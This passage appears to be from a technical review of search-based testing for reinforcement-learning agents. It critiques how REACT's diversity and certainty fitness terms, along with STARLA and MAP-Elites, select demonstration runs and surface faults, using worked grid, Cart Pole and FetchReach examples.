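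Now suppose the set contains only the run from the top left corner, and the program tries starting the agent in the cell just below that corner. A faulty policy makes the agent stand still there for the whole run. This failure gets a population diversity score of 0.27, the same as another perfect walk from a different corner, even though it reveals a serious fault right next to a successful start.

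Altmann and colleagues accept the first half of this but argue that a set of optimal runs that are far apart still helps a person interpret the policy. That's reasonable, since a viewer who sees the agent succeed from four sides learns that it doesn't depend on one approach. But a tester could get the same four runs by picking the corners by hand, so they are poor evidence that the search has found anything.

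Comparing the distance between runs with the distance between their starts would separate the two cases. The perfect runs from neighbouring corners are about three cells apart on average, while their starts are eight cells apart. The frozen agent's run is also about three cells from its neighbour, but their starts are only one cell apart. A tester looking for faults would want to see a large change in behaviour after a small change in the start.

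### Inputs, paths and outcomes

Diversity can refer to the inputs of a test, the paths the agent takes, or the outcomes. Inputs are diverse if the initial states are far apart, and paths are diverse if the agent does different things on the way. Outcomes are diverse if the runs end differently, for instance in different final states or with different returns. REACT searches over inputs and measures the diversity of paths. Altmann and colleagues then check the result using the spread of returns, which is a measure of outcome diversity.

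Diverse paths don't guarantee diverse outcomes. On the four by five grid, suppose run A is already in the set and the next run starts in the first cell of the second row. With one policy, the agent walks to the end of that row and steps up to the target, which scores 0.16. With another, it moves back and forth between the third and fourth cells until its 100 steps run out, which scores about 0.2. Although only the first agent reaches the target, the scores are close because both agents stay one row below A for almost the whole run.

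Mazouni and colleagues found a similar gap in Lunar Lander. Their inputs were two numbers that set the initial force on the spacecraft. They described each path by where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was descending then, and compared outcomes by the distances between final states. MAP-Elites and novelty search both produced failures with far more varied first contacts than random testing did, but the final states of those failures were up to 30 per cent closer together than those from random testing.

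Mazouni and colleagues suggest this is because the craft can touch down in many different places, then slide towards the landing pad and hit the same edge of the terrain each time. They kept the shape of the ground fixed, which would make this more likely. The number of failures may also have contributed. MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing, and adding more points to the same region brings nearest neighbours closer even if the overall spread stays the same.

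Their Taxi task, in which an agent picks up and delivers a passenger on an 18 by 13 map, showed the opposite pattern. They described each path by the number of actions before the pick-up and the number between pick-up and drop-off. By this measure, the fuzzer MDPFuzz found no more behaviours than random testing, but its failures ended in states that were up to 50 per cent further apart.

The Taxi descriptor has the same problem as the four corners. A taxi that starts farther from its passenger needs more actions to get there, so a perfect driver will fill many cells of the archive simply because the distances vary.

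### The effect of arrival order

Population diversity depends on which runs are already in the set, so it changes with the order in which the program scores them. Take runs A, B and D from the small grid, and suppose that the set has room for only two. B arrives first and stays. (The formula gives no value for the first run, since there is nothing to compare it with, and the published algorithm doesn't specify one.)

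| Order of arrival | Score of A | Score of D | Run dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, D | 0.36 | 0.17 | D |
| B, D, A | 0.17 | 0.23 | A |

Both orders contain the same three runs. In the first, the search keeps two full walks from different sides. In the second, it drops A and keeps D, a single step onto the target, although A is further from B than D is.

In the 2024 algorithm, every run keeps the score it received on arrival, which can leave early candidates with scores that are too high. A stored score can also become too low. For example, if D arrives last, it scores 0.17 because it is close to A. If the search later removes A, D's nearest neighbour becomes B and its true score rises to 0.23, but the program still uses 0.17.

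No two runs in the final set can be closer than the lowest population diversity score stored in that set, leaving out the first run's. When the later run of any pair arrived, the program compared it with the earlier one, so the distance between them is at least the score the later run received then. If population diversity alone decided selection, removing the lowest scorers would steadily raise the minimum score.

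The average stored fitness is less reliable as a measure of diversity. A newcomer replaces an existing candidate only if it scores higher, so the average can't fall from one generation to the next, and an increase is weak evidence that the set as a whole has become more varied. To check this, a tester has to recompute the distances between the final runs.

Rescoring after every generation would also take little computation, because the program already has the runs. For ten runs, it would compare 45 pairs. The general quality-diversity algorithm that Mazouni and colleagues adapted can update every score in the archive at the end of each generation. In REACT, the program would have to remove candidates one at a time and rescore the rest after each removal. Otherwise both members of a duplicate pair would score zero, and the search could discard both.

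### Archives with fixed cells

MAP-Elites avoids shifting scores by fixing the boundaries of its cells before the search begins. A run with a given descriptor always belongs in the same cell, whatever the archive contains. A given set of runs therefore produces the same final archive regardless of the order in which they are added, apart from ties. The order still affects the search because the algorithm breeds new starts from the runs currently in the archive.

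Fixed cells also make it possible to compare searches by how many cells each one fills. Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, point out that these counts are directly comparable only if the searches use the same cells. The population diversity scores of two REACT sets are similarly hard to compare, since each run's score depends on its neighbours.

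However, the cell boundaries are arbitrary, so two almost identical landings count as different if a boundary falls between them, and two landings at opposite ends of a cell count as the same. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem because it changes continuously as landings move closer together or further apart.

Fixed archives can also be far too large for a person to watch. Mazouni and colleagues used 50 intervals for each of two features, which makes 2,500 cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten intervals for each of six features would make a million. To get ten demonstrations, a tester would need very coarse cells or a second selection from the archive.

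Some quality-diversity methods have no fixed cells and add a run to the archive only if it is further than a set threshold from those already there. Order matters here too, because an earlier run can block later ones like it. The threshold must also suit the descriptor's units. In their novelty search, Mazouni and colleagues used 0.9 for Taxi, where the descriptor counts actions, and 0.005 for the other two tasks.

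### Choosing the behaviour descriptor

In any type of archive, the descriptor determines which differences the search can detect. For maze-like tasks, researchers usually use the agent's last position as the descriptor, according to Feiden and Garcke. This would work badly on REACT's grid because all successful runs end at the target and would share one cell, although it would separate failures that end in different places.

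Recording positions at several moments during the run keeps more of the path, but each additional moment adds dimensions to the descriptor. Feiden and Garcke propose a general alternative based on visit frequencies. They divide the combinations of states and actions into bins, run the policy once, and use the share of steps in each bin as the descriptor, so its entries add up to 1. When the agent gets stuck in the small-grid example, 98 per cent of the recorded positions are in two cells, whereas the positions in the successful walk along the same row are spread equally over its six cells. Visit frequencies therefore separate two runs that population diversity scores almost alike.

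These shares approximate what reinforcement-learning theory calls the occupancy measure, *x*(*s*, *a*), the expected proportion of steps in which the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*. Feiden and Garcke restate a theorem that the policy can be recovered from it:

π(*a* | *s*) = *x*(*s*, *a*) / Σ *x*(*s*, *a′*)

The sum covers all actions *a′* available in state *s*. The result holds for every state the agent can reach, provided the policy doesn't change over time. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, had earlier defined diversity by occupancy, because policies with different occupancy measures visit different states on average. They turned this definition into a reward for training an agent to find varied ways of doing a task well.

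Both papers compare different policies, whereas a tester runs one policy from different starts. The ratio in the formula is therefore the same for every start, and only how often the agent visits each state can vary. This supports REACT's decision to compare runs by where the agent goes, at least on the grid, where the position is the entire state.

In FetchReach, a descriptor based only on positions misses more. The initial state includes the target, so the program can create two runs with the gripper's starting point and target swapped. If the arm follows the same straight line in both, the runs cover nearly the same positions and their population diversity is close to zero, even though their tasks are opposite. Adding actions to the descriptor would separate the runs, because the arm pushes in opposite directions.

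Visit frequencies lose the order of events. *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Feiden, 2026) treats time series and visit frequencies as equivalent ways to characterise a policy's behaviour and derives general distance measures from both, but the two are not interchangeable for a single recorded run. A robot that stumbles and then recovers can have the same visit frequencies as one that walks well and then stumbles, and a tester would probably want to see both runs.

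REACT's straight-line distance also relies on the same position meaning the same thing in every run. Altmann and colleagues note that if the search also changed the environment's layout, REACT might need another measure, such as the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another.

Experiments give only limited guidance on which descriptor to choose. Feiden and Garcke tested theirs on four simulated walking and maze tasks, where it was competitive with descriptors designed for each task. It beat the best existing general-purpose descriptor on one task and matched it on the other three. But they judged each method by the best single solution it found, which indicates whether diversity helps a search escape dead ends. They did not test whether the descriptor picks out differences a person would notice.

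Mazouni and colleagues tested more directly how the choice of features affects fault-finding. In Bipedal Walker, they tried four pairs of features, such as the robot's distance from the goal and the angle of its body, each averaged over the run. Novelty search found about 90 per cent more faults than random testing with the best pair, and about 20 per cent fewer with the worst. MAP-Elites varied much less, finding between 11.5 and 30 per cent more faults than random testing. They attribute this to MAP-Elites also selecting for low reward, which leads it towards failures even when the features are poorly chosen. REACT leaves reward out of its fitness, so it depends more heavily on how it measures difference.

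## What behavioural certainty measures

Certainty depends on how strongly the policy favoured the actions it took, so unlike the two diversity measures, it can distinguish two runs that pass through exactly the same cells. It is easy to misread because it does not measure whether those actions were right.

### The average over a run

Altmann and colleagues define the certainty of a run τ as

*C*(τ) = (1 / |τ|) Σ π(*a* | *s*)

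The sum covers every state *s* in the run and the action *a* that the agent took there, and |τ| is the number of steps. Suppose the agent reaches the target in four steps, and the policy gave its moves probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.95. These add up to 3.20, and dividing by the four steps gives a certainty of 0.80.

A run in which every move had a probability of 0.80 would get the same score, although the agent's doubt is spread evenly rather than concentrated in one cell. In longer runs, the average can almost completely hide a doubtful step. If 15 of 16 moves have a probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.30, the certainty is still 0.95. A tester looking for such a step would do better to record the lowest probability in the run.

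The score also depends on whether the agent samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. Suppose the policy gives moving up a probability of 0.9 and moving left a probability of 0.1. An agent that always takes the most probable action adds 0.9 to the sum. An agent that samples adds 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.1 otherwise, which averages 0.82. Both agents have the same policy, so a low score from a sampling agent may only mean that it happened to take an unlikely action.

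The lowest possible certainty score also depends on how many actions a task allows. The most probable action has a probability of at least 0.25 when there are four actions and at least 0.5 when there are two. If the agent always takes the most probable action, a certainty of 0.5 is therefore the minimum in Cart Pole, where it can only choose left or right, but well above the minimum on the grid, where it has four moves.

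### Other ways to measure it

The highest probability ignores how the policy divides the rest. Two common alternatives take this into account. One is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions. The other is the entropy of the whole distribution,

*H* = −Σ π(*a* | *s*) log₂ π(*a* | *s*)

which is 0 bits when one action has all the probability and, with four actions, 2 bits when all are equally likely. A high gap means certainty, while a high entropy means uncertainty.

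| Probabilities of the four moves | Highest probability | Gap | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.79 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.00 |

The two middle rows have the same highest probability, but the gap and entropy rank them in opposite orders. An even split between two moves has the maximum uncertainty when measured by the gap, because a tiny change could alter the choice. It is less uncertain than the row above when measured by entropy, because the policy has ruled out two of the four moves. The gap is therefore more useful to a tester who wants to know how easily the agent's action could change, and entropy to one who wants to know how many actions the agent might still take.

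None of these measures shows by itself whether a state is unfamiliar, since each uses only the probabilities that the policy gives in that state. If the policy were a table with a separate row for each cell, an unvisited cell would keep its initial equal probabilities, and low certainty would reveal it. In a neural network, which has no separate rows, every update made in a familiar cell also changes the output in cells that the agent has never visited.

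A network can assign a very high probability to one action even in cells far from those the agent trained in. It usually computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two actions, a score difference of 3 gives the higher-scoring action a probability of 0.95, and a difference of 6 gives it 0.998. If the difference keeps growing as the agent moves away from its training cells, certainty will be highest where the agent has the least experience.

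Disagreement among several trained copies of an agent can indicate that a state is unfamiliar. The tester trains, say, five copies from different random initial weights. Training tends to push the copies towards the same answer in states that all five visited often. In states they rarely saw, the answer depends more on the initial weights, so the copies may disagree even if each is confident.

The tester can measure this disagreement as the entropy of the five models' averaged probabilities minus the average of their separate entropies. Suppose each model gives 0.97 to its preferred move and 0.01 to each of the others, as in the first row of the table. If all five prefer the same move, the result is zero. If two prefer up, two prefer left and one prefers down, the averaged distribution has an entropy of 1.59 bits and each model alone has 0.24 bits, so the disagreement is 1.35 bits. Each model's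 highest probability, gap and entropy are the same in both cases.

This measure can also be wrong. Models can disagree in a familiar state because they have learned different but equally good routes, and they can make the same mistake because they all trained from the same cell. Comparing the models' predicted returns instead of their chosen actions would help with the first problem, since equally good routes have equal returns. Training five agents also takes a lot of compute, and a tester who has the training records can instead check whether the agent ever visited the state.

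Altmann and colleagues expect the two diversity measures to expose weaknesses in states that were rare in training. They add certainty to capture variety in the agent's decisions, and they do not claim that it detects unfamiliar states.

### Which way the search should push

A search can reward low certainty to find states where the policy is nearly undecided, or high certainty to get demonstrations that are clear and likely to happen again. It can also reward neither and use certainty only to tell runs apart.

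The REACT paper describes the first use and implements the last. Altmann and colleagues write that they are "interested in trajectories with low certainties", because these lead to more varied decisions and perhaps to failure. However, certainty enters their fitness function only through this distance, where the minimum is over the runs *t* already in the set and *D* is local diversity:

min √[ (*D*(τ) − *D*(*t*))² + (*C*(τ) − *C*(*t*))² ]

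Because the formula squares each difference, it rewards a run as much for being more certain than its neighbours as for being less certain. For example, if two runs have the same local diversity but certainties of 0.9 and 0.6, either one scores 0.3 when added to a set that contains the other.

Whether the search favours uncertain or confident runs depends on the policy. If most runs of a well-trained agent have a certainty of about 0.95, an uncertain run stands out, so the search will tend to keep it, as the paper intends. Once that run is in the set, another with the same certainty and local diversity scores zero on this term. If most runs of a barely trained agent have a certainty of about 0.4, the search will favour the confident ones.

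The formula makes more sense than the stated preference for low certainty when the goal is to show a person the range of an agent's behaviour. A set chosen for low certainty would leave out what the agent does decisively, and a viewer would conclude that the agent is undecided everywhere. A tester looking for undecided states would have to change the formula, for example by adding 1 − *C*(τ) to the score.

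Rewarding high certainty makes most sense when the agent samples its actions, because without that reward the viewer may see behaviour the agent rarely repeats. If the environment is deterministic, the chance that the agent repeats the same sequence of actions is the product of their probabilities. For a run of *n* steps, this product can't exceed *C*(τ)^*n*. A 16-step run with a certainty of 0.9 will therefore happen again in at most 19 per cent of attempts from the same start, and one with a certainty of 0.99 in at most 85 per cent. Certainty has to be very close to 1 before a long demonstration is typical of what the agent does. If repeatability is the aim, the product is a better score than the average, because one very unlikely action makes the whole run unlikely.

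"Certainty" can also refer to the outcome. *ACTER* presents a method that starts from a failure and evolves alternative sequences of actions. It looks for sequences that change little and would have prevented the failure with high certainty, even when the environment is partly random. A policy could give such a sequence almost no probability, so this kind of certainty doesn't measure how certain the policy was about its actions.

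### Certain and wrong, uncertain and right

When a policy gives an action a probability of 0.8, an agent that samples from the policy will take that action 80 per cent of the time. This doesn't imply that the action is right 80 per cent of the time. A weather forecaster's 0.8 probability of rain, by contrast, is a prediction, and we can check whether it rains on about 80 per cent of the days with that forecast.

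Uncertainty can be harmless when two routes are equally good. Suppose the target is two cells up and two cells to the right, and a perfect policy splits its probability evenly whenever both moves bring the agent closer. If the agent goes up twice and then right twice, its moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, so the certainty is 0.75. If it alternates between up and right, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the certainty is 0.63. If it starts directly below the target, the certainty is 1. All these runs are optimal, and their scores differ only because some routes pass through more cells where both moves help. A second perfect policy that always goes up before going right would score 1 every time.

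The training algorithm can produce such splits by design. Soft actor-critic, which Altmann and colleagues used for FetchReach, rewards the agent for varying its actions. In the ideal case, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* to the power of *Q*(*s*, *a*) / α, where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*, including the bonus for variety, and α sets the size of that bonus. If there are two actions and one is worth 2 points more, the policy chooses the better one with a probability of 0.88 when α = 1, but only 0.55 when α = 10. The agent has the same information about the two actions in both cases, so certainty is a poor basis for comparing agents trained with different settings.

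The tester can check whether uncertainty matters by returning the agent to the same state, forcing each likely action in turn, and letting the policy continue. If every action leads to success, the uncertainty is harmless. A nearly even split between actions is worrying in states like those HIGHLIGHTS selects, where a different action would greatly change the outcome, but it is usually unimportant elsewhere.

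The opposite case, in which a confident policy fails, is more dangerous. From some starting positions on REACT's grid, the agent stands still until its time runs out. If the agent samples its actions, this failure requires a very confident policy. Beside a single wall, only one of the four moves keeps the agent in place. If the policy gave that move a probability of 0.95, the chance of choosing it 100 times in a row would be 0.6 per cent. For an even chance of staying there for all 100 steps, the probability would have to be 0.993. A less certain agent would soon move away and might still find the target.

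The frozen run therefore has almost the same certainty as a confident walk to the target, and a search that rewarded low certainty would miss it. Certainty alone doesn't show whether a policy has settled on the right action. REACT could still keep the run because it also measures where the agent goes.

### Policies without usable probabilities

Some policies assign all the probability in each state to a single action. Every run of such a policy has a certainty of exactly 1, however good or bad the run is, so the certainty term in REACT's formula is always zero. Altmann and colleagues describe REACT as suitable for any model that provides action probabilities, but these policies provide them only trivially.

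Such a policy may behave identically to one that computes a full set of probabilities and always takes the most likely action, but only the latter lets the tester read the probabilities before the program picks an action. Some agents output expected returns for their actions instead, and the tester can convert these into probabilities with a softmax. The result depends on the scale chosen for the conversion, much as it depends on α in soft actor-critic.

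Continuous actions cause a more serious problem. In FetchReach, the agent applies a force in three dimensions. Any exact force has a probability of zero, so π(*a* | *s*) has to be a probability density, and a density can exceed 1. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at the centre is 1 / (σ√(2π)). With σ = 0.1, this is 3.99 for one component of the force and 3.99³, or about 63, for three independent components. With σ = 0.5, the density for three components is 0.51.

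Altmann and colleagues say they did not weight the fitness terms because they "defined all components of the joint fitness to be normalized". The certainty term is normalized on the grid, where it is an average of probabilities and must lie between 0 and 1. For FetchReach, it is normalized only if the program first converts the density to a bounded number. If the program uses the density directly, differences in certainty could be dozens of times larger than the highest possible population diversity.

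A density also depends on the units. If engineers express the same force in units one tenth the size, every force value becomes ten times larger and the three-dimensional density falls by a factor of 1,000, although the arm moves as before. Entropy doesn't fully solve this, because for continuous actions it also depends on the units and can be negative. With σ = 0.1, it is −1.27 bits per component. The gap between the two best actions doesn't exist for continuous actions, since there is always another action arbitrarily close to the best one.

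A bounded alternative is the probability that the agent would choose a force close to the one it took. With a tolerance of 0.1 on each of the three components, this probability at the centre of the distribution is 0.32 for σ = 0.1 and much lower for σ = 0.5. It doesn't change with the units, as long as the tolerance is converted too. The tester has to choose the tolerance, preferably a difference in force too small to affect the task.

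### STARLA, a search that rewards uncertainty

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a search that does favour low certainty. STARLA looks for runs in which the agent breaks a safety requirement, regardless of the return. It evolves whole runs, stored as sequences of states and actions, whereas REACT evolves only the initial states.

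The search begins with 1,500 runs from random starts. It tries to minimise three scores for each run. The first is the return, since runs with low returns are more likely to contain a fault if the reward function penalises unsafe behaviour. The second is 1 minus the predicted probability of a fault. Minimising this score favours runs with a high probability of a fault, although the review by Mazouni and colleagues describes it as favouring a low one. The third is the gap in probability between the two most likely actions, averaged over the run.

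The predictions come from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained it on runs from the agent's own training and from random tests, each labelled as faulty or not. To simplify the input, they grouped states if the agent's estimated return for each action was roughly the same across them. The forest's only input is which groups a run passes through. In Cart Pole, grouping reduced about 250,000 recorded states to 1,035 groups, and the forest classified 97 per cent of unseen runs correctly. In their second task, Mountain Car, there were 93 groups and the forest classified 99 per cent correctly.

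The groups also make crossover possible. The program cuts a run at a random step, finds another run that passes through the group where the cut fell, and swaps the rest of the two runs. It doesn't execute the result, which saves simulation time. To mutate a run, the program slightly changes one state, for example by adjusting the angle of the pole or the speed of the cart, and then runs the agent from there.

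STARLA rewards a small gap because, Zolfagharian and colleagues argue, when an agent is nearly tied between two actions, a slight change to the state can switch its choice and send the run somewhere new. In their example, a car drives fast enough to earn its reward and has a low risk of collision, but is very unsure of its next action. Neither the return nor the predicted risk is a reason for the search to keep this run, but the small gap is. The search treats low certainty as a sign that a run is worth mutating, not as a fault.

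Selection keeps the runs that do best on each score separately. An archive stores every run that passes the threshold for at least one score. The thresholds were a return of 70 in Cart Pole and −180 in Mountain Car, a predicted fault probability of 95 per cent, and an average gap of 0.04. In Cart Pole, which has two actions, a gap of 0.04 means the agent gives them probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. The search ends when it has met all three thresholds, or after ten generations. The program then executes the archived runs to check whether the agent actually behaves that way and fails.

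Both agents were deep Q-networks, which output an expected return for each action and take the action with the highest, so the action probabilities must be calculated from those returns. With an ordinary softmax, a gap of 0.04 between the two probabilities in Cart Pole means the expected returns differ by 0.08. With a different conversion, the same threshold would correspond to a different gap in returns.

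Zolfagharian and colleagues counted a fault in Cart Pole when the cart moved more than 2.4 units from the centre of its track, but not when the pole fell over. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb the right-hand hill. They counted a fault there when the car left the track on the left. The researchers ran STARLA 20 times on each task and compared it with random tests that executed the same number of runs. They made this comparison once without counting the initial 1,500 runs, as when another organisation supplies them, and once with those runs counted.

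| Task and treatment of the initial runs | Runs executed | Faults found by STARLA | Faults found by random testing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | +32% |
| Cart Pole, counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | +25% |
| Mountain Car, free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | +19% |
| Mountain Car, counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | +11% |

The differences are statistically significant, but the faults were not rare. A third of the random Cart Pole runs and 13 per cent of the random Mountain Car runs failed. The Cart Pole agent kept the pole up for an average of only 124 of 200 steps, and its reward function did not specifically penalise leaving the track. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that they expect far fewer faults in real applications. Their results therefore show a moderate gain on weak agents but provide little evidence about agents that fail once in 100,000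 runs.

The faults also need some caution, because a run assembled from two halves may be one that the agent would never produce. When the agent departs from the stored actions during the final check, the program shows it the stored state in place of the simulator's, and discards the run only if the agent still chooses differently. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the two states were usually similar, with a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94 per cent of these cases in Cart Pole. But cosine distance compares only the proportions between the numbers in a state. If one state has twice the position, speeds and angle of another, the distance between them is zero, although one pole is leaning twice as far. Mazouni and colleagues also list the realism of the altered runs among STARLA's weaknesses, along with its many settings and the new states that fit none of the known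 groups. In Cart Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues found 209 groups of such states on average, compared with 1,035 known groups.

These results don't show how much the certainty score contributed. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared the complete program with random testing, but did not repeat the search without the score. They report that STARLA worked better with thresholds of 0.04 for the certainty score and 95 per cent for the predicted risk. The settings therefore matter, but this doesn't show that the search would find fewer faults without the score.

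It may not have helped much. In the Cart Pole comparison with free initial runs, only 44 per cent of the runs that STARLA executed were faulty, and in Mountain Car only 16 per cent. The rate should be much higher if runs could enter the archive only through a reliable fault predictor with a threshold of 95 per cent. Runs that entered through a small gap or a low return alone may have lowered the rate. Spliced runs that the agent could not reproduce would also lower it, as would poor predictions for such runs, and the published totals don't separate these causes.

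A rule that Zolfagharian and colleagues extracted from Cart Pole faults suggests why a small gap may be a poor guide in that task. It describes runs in which the cart is near the right-hand end of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right. The agent has to push right to keep the pole up, and the cart leaves the track. Pushing right is clearly better for the pole, so the gap is probably large. The gap is probably smallest when the pole is nearly upright in the middle of the track, where a push either way does little harm. A search for low certainty may therefore lead towards the safest states, unless mutation turns those runs into something worse.

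## How the three fitness terms conflict

REACT's joint fitness combines population diversity, local diversity and certainty in one number. For a run τ and the set *T* of runs that the search currently holds, it is

*F*(τ, *T*) = *D*population(τ, *T*) + min √[ (*D*(τ) − *D*(*t*))² + (*C*(τ) − *C*(*t*))² ]

The local term, after the plus sign, is the distance described in the previous section between a run and the nearest run already in the set, measured in local diversity *D* and certainty *C*.

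A single run can rarely visit many different states, show the policy to be uncertain and differ from all the other runs at once, so the fitness function has to let a better score on one term make up for a worse score on another.

### Three runs on the grid

An agent that always makes its most probable move could produce three different runs on the grid, which has 81 free cells. In run A, the agent walks straight to the target through 6 cells with a certainty of 0.95. In run B, it wanders through 24 cells with a certainty of 0.45. In run C, it stands still in one cell until time runs out, again with a certainty of 0.95.

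| Run | Cells visited | Local diversity | Certainty | Local diversity + certainty | Local diversity + (1 − certainty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct walk | 6 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| B, wandering | 24 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| C, standstill | 1 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

A search that added local diversity and certainty would rank both A and the standstill above B. If it added local diversity and uncertainty instead, it would choose B and rank the standstill last. Either sum would fill the set with one kind of run.

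REACT's distance avoids this. If the set holds either A or B, the other gets a local term of √(0.22² + 0.50²) = 0.55, which favours keeping both. But about five sixths of the squared distance comes from certainty, and only one sixth from the 18 extra cells. To add as much distance as a difference of 0.5 in certainty, a run would have to visit 41 more cells than its neighbour, about half the grid.

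Run C is only 0.06 from A because they have the same certainty and differ by five cells. A successful run that starts beside the target and steps onto it with the same certainty would be 0.05 from A. The local term is therefore small and nearly equal for a perfect run and a complete failure.

Population diversity can still get C into the set, depending on where the agent stands. Suppose A follows the top row to a target in the corner. If C's agent stands in the cell just behind A's start, C has a population diversity of 0.28 and a joint fitness of 0.34. If it stands in the corner diagonally opposite the target, C's population diversity is 0.85 and its joint fitness is 0.91, even though the agent fails equally badly in both places.

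Another weakness of the formula is that it finds the nearest neighbour twice, once by position and once by local diversity and certainty, and the two neighbours can be different runs. Suppose the set holds a confident walk X with a certainty of 0.9 and, four cells away on average, a hesitant walk Y with a certainty of 0.5. A new run goes alongside X, one cell away, and has a certainty of 0.5. All three runs cover ten cells. The new run gets 0.09 for population diversity because it is close to X, and nothing from the local term because it matches Y in coverage and certainty. Yet it is worth showing, because the policy suddenly becomes undecided right beside a confident walk. If the program measured the complete distance to each run before choosing the nearest, the new run would be 0.49 from X and 0.35 from Y, and would score 0.35. This change would need no extra runs of the agent.

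### The claim about a ratio

In the 2025 version of their work, Altmann and colleagues write that the ratio of local diversity to certainty favours "trajectories where diversity is maximized relative to policy uncertainty". But the formula in that version is unchanged and contains no ratio.

The sentence also has two conflicting readings. Dividing local diversity by certainty gives 0.08 for A and 0.66 for B, so B scores much higher. Dividing it by uncertainty, as the second half of the sentence suggests, gives 1.48 for A and 0.54 for B, so A scores higher. The actual local term is 0.55 for whichever of them arrives second.

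The distance also does not indirectly track the ratio of local diversity to certainty. A run with values of 0.1 and 0.3 has the same ratio as one with 0.3 and 0.9, but the two are 0.63 apart. A and C are only 0.06 apart, although A's ratio is six times C's.

The claim holds if the set is mostly short, confident runs, because the runs furthest from it are then long and uncertain, with a high ratio of local diversity to certainty. As with certainty alone, the preference for these runs comes from what the set already contains.

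### Wandering and certainty

An undecided agent tends to wander, which raises its local diversity and lowers its certainty. If this always happened, local diversity and certainty would conflict when added together, and certainty would usually dominate the sum because it varies over a wider range.

Diversity and certainty are only loosely linked. A direct walk from the far corner visits 17 cells and can be confident at every step. A badly trained policy can also lead the agent along a long detour while giving each move a probability of 0.95. An agent that paces between two cells visits almost nothing new, and its certainty may be high or low. Altmann and colleagues describe low certainty as a sign that the policy "hesitates or oscillates between competing actions". But if the policy gives a probability of 0.99 to moving right in one cell and 0.99 to moving left in the next, the agent will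 oscillate until its time runs out with a certainty of 0.99.

The distance form is reasonable because the link between local diversity and uncertainty varies with the policy. It rewards runs in which the agent wanders confidently, and short runs in which it hesitates, whenever the set lacks them. With a sum of local diversity and uncertainty, both kinds of run would get middling scores and the search might never keep either. When local diversity and uncertainty do rise together, the distance partly counts the same difference twice. The search then gives more weight to the difference between direct, confident runs and wandering, hesitant ones, and less to differences in where the agent went.

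### Lucky runs

When an agent samples its actions, a less certain policy tends to produce more varied runs from the same start, but REACT records only one of them. Because the fitness function rewards distance from the other runs, a run that is unusual by chance scores higher than an ordinary one from the same start, and the search keeps it.

Suppose that from a certain cell the agent walks straight to the target nine times out of ten and wanders the tenth time, and that only a wandering run would earn a place in the set. A single run from that cell then has a 10 per cent chance of being included. With the settings for the grid, however, the search executes about 530 runs, or six to seven on average for each of the 81 cells. After seven runs, the chance that a wandering run is included is 52 per cent. The viewer would then see the agent wander from that cell and could not tell that this is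 the exception.

In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) treat such cases as a separate class of problem, in which a candidate's fitness and behaviour descriptor are distributions rather than fixed values. Their experiments again showed the limits of MAP-Elites under these conditions. As Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, a controller that makes a robot walk in only 1 per cent of attempts will enter the archive if the robot happens to walk in the one attempt the program measures. They call a solution reproducible if it behaves similarly each time.

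Luck matters less for a demonstration than for a controller. An engineer who takes a lucky controller from an archive will run it again, and it will probably fail. A demonstration records something the agent did, so it remains valid evidence that the agent can do it. One recording may be enough to reveal a fault. But it can't show how often the behaviour occurs, and a viewer who sees ten runs will naturally assume each is typical of its initial state.

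Reproducibility also has a different value in REACT than in the robot experiments, where a candidate that behaves differently each time is a poor solution. A candidate in REACT is a starting position, so if the agent does five different things from it, the tester has learned something about the policy. However, a single recorded run doesn't show this variation.

The problem disappears if the agent always takes its most probable action and nothing in the environment is random. A tester should therefore set how the agent chooses its actions before deciding how the fitness function should treat certainty.

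### Distant starts with the same behaviour

In the earlier nine-by-nine grid example, population diversity was 0.27 both for perfect walks from different corners and for an agent that froze just below the top left corner.

The local term separates these cases, but only slightly. If the set already holds the walk from the top left corner, another perfect walk with the same certainty stays at 0.27. The frozen run visits one cell instead of nine, so with equal certainty it gains 0.10 and reaches 0.37. This is one advantage of the joint fitness over population diversity alone.

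A small drop in certainty cancels this advantage. If the policy's average certainty on the second walk is 0.85 instead of 0.95, that walk also scores 0.37. As the previous section showed, such a drop may only mean that the agent had two equally good routes. The formula rewards this harmless drop as much as eight missing cells, which here are the whole difference between reaching the target and never moving.

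Altmann and colleagues found that, in the final set on the grid, runs with lower population diversity had larger distances in local diversity and certainty. They see this as support for using both perspectives. Some of that pattern would appear even if the two were unrelated, because the search has already removed the runs that scored low on both.

### Runs that resemble one already in the set

The program can discard a run because it resembles another, even if a viewer would have learned a lot from it alone. Suppose the set already contains a run in which the agent comes to a standstill, and the search finds another standstill in the next cell with the same certainty. The new run's local term is zero and its population diversity is 0.09, so the program will probably discard it.

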